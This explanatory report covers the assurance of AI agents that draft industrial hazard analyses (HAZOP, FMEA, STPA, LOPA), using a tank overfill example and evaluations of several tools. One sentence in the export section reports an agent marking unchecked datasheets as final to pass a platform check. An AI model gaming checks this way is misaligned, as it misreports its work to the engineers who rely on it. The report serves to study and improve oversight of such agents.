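# Assurance of AI agents that make safety judgements in industrial engineering

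## Hazard analysis, criticality and assurance explained

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways in which a plant, machine or vehicle could cause harm. Engineers record what could go wrong, why it might happen, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. They use that record to decide what protective equipment to install, how reliable it must be and how often to test it. Teams of engineers have done this work in meetings and on worksheets for decades, and AI agents now draft part of it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as document search, simulators or databases.

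In engineering, assurance means justified confidence that something is good enough for a stated use, together with the evidence and argument that justify it. Assuring an agent that drafts hazard studies therefore starts with the purpose of those studies. An error does little harm if nobody acts on it, but one that sets the wrong specification for a shutdown valve may stay in the plant for thirty years.

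### What the methods take in and what they produce

In the process industries, the usual starting point is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) guide *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes an examination session in which a team from several disciplines, under a study leader, checks every relevant part of a design for deviations from the design intent. The team brings drawings, a statement of that intent and a short list of guidewords. For a storage tank, combining the guideword "more" with the parameter "level" gives the deviation of an overfull tank. The team then records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommended actions in a worksheet row. IEC presents the technique as a supplement to codes of practice, not a substitute for them. It is meant to stimulate the participants' imagination,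 but no rule determines when their imagining is complete.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a list of components and their functions to produce a table of how each component can fail and with what effect. For instance, a tank's level gauge can stick and show a steady reading while the liquid keeps rising. FMECA adds a criticality ranking, which orders failures by how bad and how likely their consequences are. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a slide set from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes a sample sheet that multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. A vision system that misreads its surroundings gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315.

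Maintenance departments rank whole machines in a similar way. IBM's *What is asset criticality analysis?*, a page from a vendor of maintenance software, lists the decisions that depend on the ranking: which machines get real-time monitoring and which only a planned inspection, which need a duplicate, and which come first when there are more jobs than technicians. In one of its examples, a critical compressor is inspected monthly and a warehouse fan quarterly. If an agent gives the compressor the same rank as the fan, the compressor loses two out of three inspections without anyone having decided to inspect it less.

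Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled rather than how its components fail, because accidents also come from unsafe interactions between components that all work as specified (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, so a table of component failures would have had no obvious row for this accident.

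Thomas (2024) describes four steps in an STPA: define the losses and hazards, model who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. According to Thomas (2013), a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. For the tank, the controller acts unsafely if it fails to give the command "close the inlet valve" or gives it after the liquid has reached the vents. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more. This claim deserves some caution because they developed the method and support it in the handbook mainly by citing workshop presentations.

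Car makers use the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) procedure from the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers start with a description of a vehicle function and the situations in which people drive. They combine each malfunction with each relevant situation, such as unintended braking on a motorway, and rate the result. They use the ratings to derive an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. They also set safety goals that the design has to meet.

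Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) usually comes after a HAZOP. It takes a single accident scenario and estimates roughly how often it would happen with the existing safeguards. If that is too often, the gap between the estimated and tolerable frequencies sets the requirement for a further safeguard, typically an automatic one. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes what such a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. The safety integrity level (SIL) grades that required likelihood. For functions that act only when something has gone wrong, the SIL bands are those in *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop paper from the 61508 Association, an industry group for functional safety.

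| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The level determines what the plant buys, how many duplicate sensors and valves it needs, and how often staff must test them. After a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, an industry and regulator task group, which HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* quotes, insisted that the required integrity be settled before anyone installs the protective system.

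### A tank that overfills

The following numbers are illustrative. A tank holds a flammable liquid, and a control system with a level sensor stops the filling. The control fails, and the tank overfills, 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The chance that the escaping vapour ignites is 0.1, and the chance that a person is close enough to die is 0.1. Multiplied together:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 deaths per year

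The company's target for this scenario is 0.000005 per year. Dividing 0.001 by 0.000005 gives 200, so a new automatic overfill cut-off has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which is in the SIL 2 band. The factor belongs in the specification alongside the SIL, because a cut-off that achieves a factor of only 150 is also SIL 2 but would miss the target.

The figures are simple but plausible. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, about one in eleven years, as the lowest rate an analyst may claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed and managed to the process industry's safety standard. For the target, the British guidance for such tanks, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), treats a single-death scenario at between one in 100,000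 and one in a million per year as "broadly acceptable". A real study would also add up all the causes of overfilling and allow for weather, since the large vapour cloud at Buncefield formed in calm, stable air.

If the analyst changes one judgement and credits the tank's high-level alarm as an independent safeguard worth a factor of 10, the frequency drops to 0.0001 per year, the remaining gap to 20, and the requirement to SIL 1. That credit assumes that, nine times out of ten, the alarm sounds and an operator stops the pump before the tank overflows.

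But the alarm uses the same level sensor whose failure started the accident, so when the sensor sticks, the alarm does not sound. A cut-off with a factor of 20 then leaves 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005 deaths per year. This is ten times the target, although the worksheet's arithmetic is correct and shows the target exactly met. Even a device at the top of the SIL 1 band, with a factor of 100, would still leave twice the target.

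Something similar happened at Buncefield. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major-accident sites, describes how the gauge display for Tank 912 stopped changing at 03:05 on 11 December 2005 while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge had alarms at three levels, but all of them depended on the same reading, so none could sound, and the control room staff habitually relied on the alarms. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device, had left it off. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour cloud exploded shortly after six. More than 40 people were hurt, but nobody died.

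A draft standard in the papers of UKOPA (2008), the British pipeline operators' association, sets out the investigators' answer, an automatic overfill system "physically and electrically separate" from the tank gauge. The Process Safety Leadership Group then wrote the corresponding rule for LOPA, that a valid protection layer must be effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating failure and of every other layer. If the tank gauge has failed, an alarm from that gauge cannot be credited as a layer. Professionals still made the mistake in the tank example after a major explosion and after this rule was published. When regulators reviewed the studies that fuel companies submitted under the guidance, Chambers and Pearson found some that credited such an alarm.

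### Lists, ratings and calculated results

The tank study contains three kinds of output, and a test that suits one of them can be worthless for another.

The causes of overfilling, the deviations in a HAZOP, the failure modes in an FMEA and the unsafe control actions in an STPA are all open-ended lists. Nobody has the complete list, so a tester compares the agent's list with a reference analysis made by experts. Suppose the reference contains 40 hazards and the agent lists 50, of which 30 match. The agent's recall, the share of real hazards it found, is then 75%. Its precision, the share of its listed hazards that are real, is 60% if the other 20 are all spurious. Some of the 20 may instead be real hazards that the experts overlooked, in which case both figures are wrong.

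Rating severity, likelihood and criticality takes judgement, as does deciding whether two safeguards are independent enough to count separately, though the results often look like measurements. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer whose company had recorded its error probabilities but who could recall only that it had always used those values. They also cite a study in which one operator read the tank level and a second confirmed it by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Multiplying assumes that the errors are independent, but two people who work together at one site are not independent in that way, and the second check may add little. A test of an agent's ratings has to measure how far they depart from informed judgement and in which direction, which requires knowing how much the experts differ among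 themselves.

Calculated results follow from a rule or formula. For example, dividing 0.001 by 0.000005 gives a risk reduction factor of 200, which corresponds to SIL 2, and any other answer is an error. Ordinary software can check every such result with almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave a language model's calculations unchecked.

However, a calculated result is only as reliable as its inputs. The 61508 Association works through the example of a pressure cut-off with duplicated valves and three transmitters, of which two must agree. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. The factor falls to 717 when the assumed share of failures that affect several sensors at once is raised, as the standard prescribes for that arrangement. It falls to 295 after allowing for periodic tests that miss some faults (the valve test, for example, reveals 85% of them). All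 three results are SIL 2 and apply a formula correctly, so a checker that only repeats the calculation would accept any of them, even though the last represents less than half the risk reduction of the first.

### Missed hazards and false ones

A false hazard appears as a row in the table, where an engineer will usually read it and strike it out. If nobody does, the plant may pay for a safeguard it does not need. Hundreds of false rows can also tire reviewers until they skim past the rows that matter, so precision is important. A missed hazard is harder to catch because it has no row. It gets no safeguard and no LOPA, and a reviewer who checks every line of the document will find nothing wrong with any of them. The omission is discovered only when somebody thinks of the hazard independently or compares the document with another analysis, or when an accident happens.

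Omissions can also make a calculation wrong even when it looks complete. Suppose that the tank can overfill because an operator sends liquid to the wrong tank, and that this also happens 0.1 times a year. The total frequency doubles, so the cut-off has to reduce the risk by a factor of 400 instead of 200. Both factors fall within SIL 2, so the required SIL stays the same, but a device bought to achieve 200 provides only half the risk reduction needed. The Process Safety Leadership Group recorded that an earlier sample of industry studies had not identified all the initiating events, and Chambers and Pearson found that later studies still left out dominant causes known from experience.

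A whole profession can miss the same hazard. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that, before the 2005 Buncefield explosion, analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to produce a flash fire or a pool fire, with perhaps one death on the site. They had not recognised how much vapour forms when petrol cascades down the side of a tank and breaks into droplets. An agent assessed in 2004 against the best available reference analysis could therefore have scored full marks without identifying the risk of such an explosion.

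Omitting a hazard is worse than listing a false one, but the reverse is true for safeguards. The alarm in the tank example is a false entry, since that safeguard does not exist in the scenario, and it lowers the requirement. An agent that invents a relief valve, or credits one twice, does the same kind of harm as an agent that forgets a cause. It is therefore more useful to check whether each error understates the plant's risk than to count all errors together.

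### Verification, validation and the agent's role

Verification checks a piece of work against its specification. For the tank study, that means checking that the worksheet has an entry in every required column, that the multiplication is right and that 200 maps to SIL 2. Validation checks whether the work serves its purpose in the real setting. Here, that means checking that the worksheet describes the tank as it is, including its wiring, and would lead the company to buy adequate protection. The study that wrongly credits the alarm passes these verification checks but fails validation once someone traces the alarm cable back to the level sensor. A stricter specification can let verification catch this mistake, for example by requiring the analyst to name the sensor behind every safeguard, but it can only cover mistakes that someone has foreseen.

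Assurance has to cover both, and it must always be specific to a stated use. Evidence that an agent produces good first drafts for a HAZOP team to correct does not show that its SIL requirements can go to a purchasing department without review.

All of this concerns an agent that advises engineers. Much of the writing on AI in industrial safety is about a different problem, AI that runs a plant or itself acts as a safety function. Chambers, for example, analyses a self-driving factory vehicle whose AI makes all the steering and speed decisions, and adds guidewords such as "overconfidence" and "drift" to the HAZOP. His LOPA sheet treats AI components as protection layers, each with a probability of failure. In one scenario the vehicle's navigation drifts, and the first safeguard is an AI monitor credited with reducing the collision frequency by a factor of 10. The calculated frequency is one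 collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000 years. Chambers warns in the sheet that the monitor could fail together with the navigation if both learned from similar data. Without credit for the monitor, the calculated frequency would only just meet the target.

An advising agent does not fit into such a sheet because it is not a barrier between a hazard and people. Its mistakes reach the plant only through a document that engineers can read and reject, often months before anyone orders equipment. This is a considerable advantage over an AI that controls machinery directly. But a wrong judgement that survives review becomes a design fault, and periodic tests of the installed cut-off will not reveal that its specification should have been ten times stricter. A company that uses one agent for all its sites can also repeat the same misjudgement about an alarm in every tank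 study.

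## How an AI agent produces a hazard analysis

To produce a hazard analysis, an AI agent reads the plant's drawings and documents, divides the plant into parts, lists what could go wrong in each part, looks up evidence, and writes causes and consequences. Some systems also simulate the failures before they export the worksheet. At each step, the agent treats the output of the previous step as fact, so if it counts an alarm that cannot sound as a safeguard, the error may have begun several steps earlier.

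In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had the model Claude Opus 5.5 turn a written brief for a natural-gas ammonia plant into a preliminary design, including a HAZOP. The engineering files are public, but no independent engineer has reviewed the design, so the case is better evidence of how such an agent works than of the quality of its work.

### Reading drawings and documents

The main source for a HAZOP is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) points out that most industrial P&IDs are still PDF files or paper. An agent therefore often starts from an image. A small mark beside a valve symbol shows whether the valve opens or closes when it loses its air supply. If the agent misreads that mark, it can draw the wrong conclusions about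 what happens when the air supply fails, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

Models find components more reliably than they explain them. *Enginuity* (2026) tested frontier models on 494 figures from US military service manuals, and they located between 61% and 87% of the components. A grading model scored their answers to 60 expert-written questions at only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. These results are only a rough guide to how models would perform on plant drawings, which differ from the figures in service manuals.

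The connections between components are harder to read than the labels. In two industrial case studies, *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) compared a single prompt for the whole drawing with a workflow that first reads the equipment tags and then reconstructs the pipes between them. The workflow was more accurate, especially on the connections. Accurate connections matter for a HAZOP because the team follows a deviation along the pipes from one vessel to the next.

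Some newer P&IDs carry their data in machine-readable form. Alimin and Schweidtmann converted such files into a graph, in which pumps and valves are points and pipes are the links between them. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the drawings 18% more accurately from the graph than from images. GPT-5-mini reached 91% accuracy at $0.004 per question. It still got about one answer in eleven wrong, and a hazard study depends on hundreds of facts from the drawings. The ammonia plant alone has 14 P&ID sheets and 122 instruments.

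### Dividing the plant and listing deviations

A HAZOP covers the plant one section, or node, at a time. If the agent draws the boundaries badly, a connecting pipe can be left out of every node. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* is the Norwegian energy company Equinor's guide to a function in NeqSim, its open-source process simulator. To catch such errors, the guide's review list begins with a check of every node boundary against the drawing.

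The agent can also leave out an operating mode. The ammonia simulation covers only steady production of 1,500 tonnes a day, so an agent that relies on it has no flows or pressures for start-up or shutdown, when valves are in unusual positions. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026) gives every row a field for the operating mode. An engineer can then sort by mode and notice that start-up has no rows.

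Within each node, the agent must decide which deviations to consider. Equinor's *HAZOP Worksheet (IEC 61882)* offers seven guidewords and six parameters, which makes 42 combinations per node, and software can generate an empty grid for people to fill. In the ammonia study, the agent chose the deviations itself and listed 67 across 16 nodes, about four per node. A full grid would have had 672 cells, but many would make no sense ("reverse level", for example), so the difference does not prove that anything is missing. However, a grid includes a cell for every combination, even those that somebody considered and dismissed, whereas a reviewer cannot tell from the agent's list alone whether it rejected "reverse flow" at a particular pump or never thought of it.

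Software generated deviations and their consequences long before language models. In the 1990s, rule-based programs such as Purdue University's HAZOPExpert stored how a deviation at the inlet of each type of equipment affects the outlet, and traced the effect through the plant's connections. These programs covered only the equipment and effects that somebody had coded. A language model can draw on far more general knowledge, but unlike these programs, it can also produce a plausible row about something that is not in the plant, such as a valve that does not exist.

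### Retrieving evidence

Most systems search documents for relevant passages and add them to the prompt to keep the model to the facts of a particular plant. *From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at IBM to draft FMEAs from equipment manuals. The system strips out page headers and other clutter, cuts the text into pieces of at most 1,024 characters and retrieves the pieces that best match the question.

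They tested it on 12 kinds of equipment with Granite-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. The task was to list the places where each machine can fail, an average of 21 per machine.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 5% | 11% |
| Three passages | 66% | 62% |
| Five passages | 66% | 72% |
| The whole document | 99% | 84% |

Giving the model documents greatly improved its results, but it still left out about one location in six with the whole manual in the prompt. Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues wrote the test manuals themselves and included the answers, so the figures measure how well the model extracts known failures, not whether it discovers new ones.

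An FMEA in this system is a tree with five levels: the boundary of the equipment, the failure locations, the physical processes that degrade each location, their underlying causes, and the maintenance tasks that prevent them. If the model lists a wrong failure location, everything below it in the tree is wrong too. Engineers can therefore edit the output after each step, before the model builds on it.

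Models also cite standards that do not exist or do not apply. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to flag every standard it cites for verification, and their software compares the citations with a reference list. In one analysis by Claude Opus 4.8, 118 of 156 safety constraints cited a verified reference and the other 38 cited nothing, which is better than citing a fabricated source. A reference list can confirm that a standard exists, but somebody still has to read the clause to check whether it supports the row. Equinor makes that check easier by asking for the document number, revision, page and position in the figure for each piece of evidence.

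### Writing causes, consequences and safeguards

For example, in one row of the ammonia study, the node contains a furnace and the deviation is "more temperature" in the reformer tubes. The agent lists a low reading by the temperature controller as a cause, which makes the burners fire too hard and may rupture the tubes. It lists the controller's high-temperature alarm among the safeguards but marks it "not credited", because the alarm is part of the loop that caused the problem. It then recommends an independent trip.

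The tank study lacked this judgement. The platform's instruction file on crediting safeguards may have helped, and one good row is weak evidence about the other 71 scenarios. The agent judged each scenario's severity and likelihood, and ordinary software looked up the risk band in a matrix that was itself an assumption.

### Simulating the failures

A language model that writes "pressure exceeds the design limit" is guessing unless something has calculated the pressure. Equinor's function runs that calculation. An agent or engineer supplies a model of the process and chooses failures from a fixed list, which includes stuck valves, loss of cooling, pump and compressor trips, blocked outlets, instrument failure and external fire. The software first simulates the normal process, then applies each failure to a copy of the model, runs that copy, and records key pressures, temperatures and flows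 where it can. The worksheet row shows the failure, the matching guideword and the status of the simulation. The language model does none of this calculation. In Equinor's *Industrial Agentic Engineering with NeqSim*, a book of worked examples, GitHub Copilot is the agent that calls the simulator.

A simulated consequence is stronger evidence than a sentence from a language model. However, the function starts from equipment failures and translates them into deviations, so it works more like an FMEA than a HAZOP. Equinor's list of failures does not include an operator sending petrol to the wrong tank, so somebody has to add that row. Equinor tells reviewers to examine every simulation that fails to reach a solution, and to check that each change to the model represents the intended fault.

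The process model can be wrong. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected an agent to a commercial simulator and found that it needed highly detailed prompts, so the user already had to know the process well. According to *Sketch2Simulation* (2026), the same work showed that building the model step by step was more reliable than using a single prompt, which was faster but led to oversimplified models and calculation errors.

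In the ammonia case, a selection tool recommended methods for calculating the properties of the gas mixtures, but the simulator could not run them. The agent used another method and recorded the substitution. Nobody has benchmarked that method on this platform for mixtures containing ammonia or hydrogen, which flow through most of the plant.

### Exporting the worksheet

Exporting a draft can make it look more settled than it is. Schweidtmann's platform counters this with a status field. All entries in the ammonia HAZOP, including its 59 safeguards and 46 actions, are marked "proposed" because no HAZOP team has met. Equinor's function attaches flags for human review. If the user supplies a register of protective equipment, it also produces a hand-off record for LOPA. Under Equinor's rule, LOPA may credit a barrier only if it has traceable evidence and a performance standard. The tank alarm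 from the earlier example could have both and still share its sensor with the gauge, so Equinor leaves the HAZOP team to decide whether a barrier is independent.

Automatic checks before export catch the faults that their programmers anticipated. Equinor's *MCP server guide* reports software tests of the functions and data formats that agents use, but such tests cannot reveal a missing hazard. Schweidtmann tested the platform's checks by planting faults in the ammonia files. The checks caught all 19 faults that he had written with knowledge of the rules. A separate agent session then wrote 12 more without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four, including a trip that shared its transmitter with the control loop. They reported nothing when a valve that lets liquid down to lower pressure was changed to fail open. When a relief valve was set above its vessel's design pressure,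 they reported only that a file had changed.

An agent under pressure to pass a check may also satisfy the check's wording but not its purpose. In one session, an agent marked equipment datasheets as final so that the platform would count them, although nobody had checked them. An agent in a reviewing session noticed this.

### How much the model may decide

The simplest design is a single request to a language model to list the hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* rejects this design because the answers vary in structure and engineers cannot easily trace them to the inputs. The institute's assistant for hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) works in three phases. It first turns a short description into a list of system requirements, which an engineer corrects. It then proposes hazards from the corrected list, and the engineer removes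 duplicates and irrelevant entries. Finally, it suggests ratings for the harm's severity, frequency, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level (SIL) from them.

SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract on the same work, describes a related tool and a small trial on people and robots sharing a workspace. The structured workflow produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than workshops, but its list was less complete than that of experts working alone. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the model, so it indicates the direction of these differences but not their size.

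In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) use a multi-step workflow in which the model writes every column of the worksheet. The abstract does not name the models. The workflow produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes. An engineer who spends one minute on each row would need more than three hours to read them. The speed is impressive, but it does not show how many hazards the rows miss. Liang and Sin had too little industrial reference data to test the rows against, so they compare workflows with one another and ask experts for a qualitative opinion.

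At the other extreme, Vyas and colleagues use ordinary software to assemble each row of the table from a knowledge graph, a database of equipment, faults, causes and protective actions. GPT-4o-mini then only rewords the row as an explanation for operators and as a formal rule. For a small mixing and bottling plant, this gave 15 rows covering all eight faults in the graph, and the model invented no equipment. But the table has no row for any fault that engineers never entered in the graph, even if the coverage figure looks complete.

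| System | What determines the rows | What the model contributes | Where an omission can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Sin | The model, in several steps | Every column | Any step |
| Fraunhofer IKS | The model, from requirements that an engineer has corrected | Requirements, hazards and suggested ratings | The requirements or the hazard list |
| Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues | The model, from retrieved passages | Each level of the FMEA, subject to edits | The manual, the search or the model's list |
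| Equinor | Software, from a process model and a list of failures | Inputs such as nodes and safeguards | The process model or the list of failures |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Software, from control actions that the model has listed | The control actions and the text in each slot | The model's list of control actions |
| Vyas and colleagues | Software, from a knowledge graph | Wording | The knowledge graph |

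More constrained designs reduce invented content and make the output easier to check. Omissions can still occur, but in an earlier document, which reviewers may read less closely than the final worksheet.

### Constitutional Meta-STPA

Tetteh and colleagues describe a slot-filling design in unusual detail. Their tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, performs an STPA under a "constitution", a list of written principles that the software includes in the model's instructions. It proceeds as follows:

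1. The software records the model, its settings, the program version and a digital fingerprint of both the system description and the constitution.
2. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, which lists the controllers and the actions each can take. It writes all of this freely.
3. For every action of every controller, the software creates four slots, one for each way in which a control action can be unsafe.
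4. The model fills each slot with an unsafe control action or with a reason why that type does not apply.
5. For every unsafe action, the software creates another slot, and the model fills it with a safety constraint.
6. Eight automatic validators inspect the result. If the user has chosen several models, the software also compares their analyses.
7. The software always writes a data file and a readable report, but it produces a PDF or sends an email only if the validators find no errors or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

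In the tank example, the overfill cut-off can close the inlet valve. This action gives the model four slots to fill, including one for the valve closing too late, so the model cannot skip that case.

Tetteh and colleagues list the eight validators twice, with slight differences. Both lists include checks for vague wording, passive voice (which can hide who is responsible), overconfident claims, unverified standards, missing confidence levels and missing limitations. One list adds checks for leaks of sensitive data and broken links between items. The other adds a check that the analysis covers every control action and a check that it covers all four types. The validators look for patterns in the text and structure, so none can check whether a described valve exists.

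The export gate lets engineers read and repair a failed analysis while making it harder to circulate. One weakness is how the tool handles technical failures. When the model DeepSeek-V3 returned eight unusable answers, the software entered "N/A" in those slots and logged the problem. A slot marked N/A gets no safety constraint, and a reader who does not check the log could think the event in that slot cannot happen, when in fact the model's answer was cut off.

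The run record consists of the information from step 1 and a log with one line for each call to the model. Each line includes the time, the model, and fingerprints of the prompt and the answer. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character of the text, so an auditor can detect a changed system description or constitution. By default, the log leaves out the text itself to protect confidential information, so an investigator can check a copy of a prompt against its fingerprint but cannot recover the prompt from the log.

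#### Turning STPA on the tool

The "meta" in the name refers to an analysis of the tool itself. Tetteh and colleagues treated the language model, the validators, the comparison software, the export gate and the engineer as controllers, and asked how each could act unsafely. For example, the gate could release a report with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description could cause the model to miss a hazard. From this analysis they derived eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every call, recording the model version and treating the system description as data rather than instructions. Another 21 principles, including the four-way coverage and the ban on invented standards, govern what the model writes.

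They then ran the tool on a description of itself and searched the output for wording that matched each principle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight operating principles. The older pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, recovered 12 writing principles and three operating principles. On a second tool, which reviews code, the Claude models recovered 17 writing principles and eight operating principles.

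Tetteh and colleagues conclude that capable models can derive the principles from the tool's design alone. Their experiment does not isolate that ability, because the models' instructions included the full constitution, and several of its eight principles specify which unsafe action to report. There is some evidence that models can also identify the hazards unprompted, since the GPT pair identified six of the eight without a constitution. But the researchers report no such run for the Claude pair, so its perfect score may partly reflect good instruction-following.

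A second experiment tested behaviour with 20 short requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations, skipped types of unsafe action and overconfident verdicts. Each answer scored 0, 1 or 2. The 21 writing principles raised the mean from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%. Adding the eight operating principles brought no further gain. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect, with a mean of 1.05.

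The effect is large and statistically clear even with only 20 requests (p = 0.0004), and it supports giving a model specific instructions for the task. The description of the experiment does not include the model's name. The scoring rubric also gives points for much the same habits that the principles require, so a higher score means more disciplined reporting, but not necessarily that the model found more real hazards. No practising safety engineers have independently scored the analyses or the answers.

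In an early exploratory run, the tool recovered all eight operating principles only under the strongest constitution. This result did not replicate when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using a fixed random seed and the setting that minimises random variation. The models recovered six principles with no constitution and three with the full one. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0.

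The measure also depends on the length of the description. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded the description of the tool from 66 to 490 words without adding any components, the number of principles recovered rose from four to eight. They reported the failed replication and now advise against using the measure as a score to maximise.

#### Full slots and missing control actions

The tool ensures that every slot has an entry, but the number of slots depends on the control structure the model produces. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o averaged 45 slots per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. At four slots per control action, that is about 11 and 46 actions per system, respectively. Some of this gap may come from duplicates or a finer level of detail. The software would mark both analyses as complete, and it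 cannot detect whether the shorter one left out an action that could kill somebody.

The same can happen with the tank. If the model leaves out the operator who chooses which tank receives the petrol, the software creates no slots for that choice, and the analysis omits the hazard of petrol going into the wrong tank. If the model wrongly shows the alarm with its own sensor, it can fill all four slots for the alarm sensibly and still describe wiring that the plant does not have. Somebody has to compare the control structure with the drawings and with how people operate the site to find either mistake.

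An entry can also be wrong even when its structure is correct. The validators require a measurable constraint, and a model can meet that requirement by making up a number. For example, "The cut-off shall close the inlet valve within 60 seconds of the high-level signal" names a controller, an action and a time limit, so it would pass that check even if the tank overflows after 40 seconds.

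## How far human experts agree, and what they miss

Testers usually score an agent's hazard analysis against one made by experts. The score means little if another team of experts would have produced a different analysis, or if every team would have missed the same hazards. Researchers were studying both problems long before language models existed.

### Two exercises on ammonia storage

Between 1988 and 1990, 11 European teams each analysed the same ammonia storage site in an exercise led by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Their results differed very widely, but according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes.

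*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an exercise in which seven experienced teams, including one from HSE, analysed the risks of the same real site. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and stations for unloading ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, made one site visit and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each team looked for hazards and calculated the risks with its own methods. The teams then repeated some calculations with common inputs to show which differences remained.

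All seven teams found the most important scenarios, although the scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail. In a footnote, Lauridsen and colleagues limit this claim to the scenarios that dominate the calculated risk. They warn that applying it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and preventive measures. Prevention is the main purpose of a HAZOP. The teams' own reports also stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot count the hazards that one team listed and another missed.

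The published figures show much more about frequencies. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 releases would happen. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of those releases.

| Release | Teams' own inputs | Common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Connection to a ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 600 |
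| Connection to a truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the pipes, the teams mostly disagreed about facts. The 10-inch pipe was 10 metres long in one analysis and 900 metres in two others. One team assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all the time. Plant staff could have settled such questions, so Lauridsen and colleagues treat these differences as a weakness of the exercise rather than of risk analysis in general. However, an AI agent that receives a set of documents and cannot question an operator is in much the same position as these teams.

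Common inputs reduced disagreement far less for the unloading arms, where the teams had to rely on judgement. One team divided the failure of the truck connection into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found published failure data only for the broken arm and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was one failure in about 480 years, while no other team expected more than one in about 170,000 years. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right. But a team's estimate can also differ widely from the others because its model is more detailed, and a test that scores teams by closeness to the average would penalise it either way.

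The disagreement grew for the truck tank because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude, with one exception, but their summary shows ratios above 100 for four of the 11 releases. Even a ratio of 44 could change the required SIL by one or two levels.

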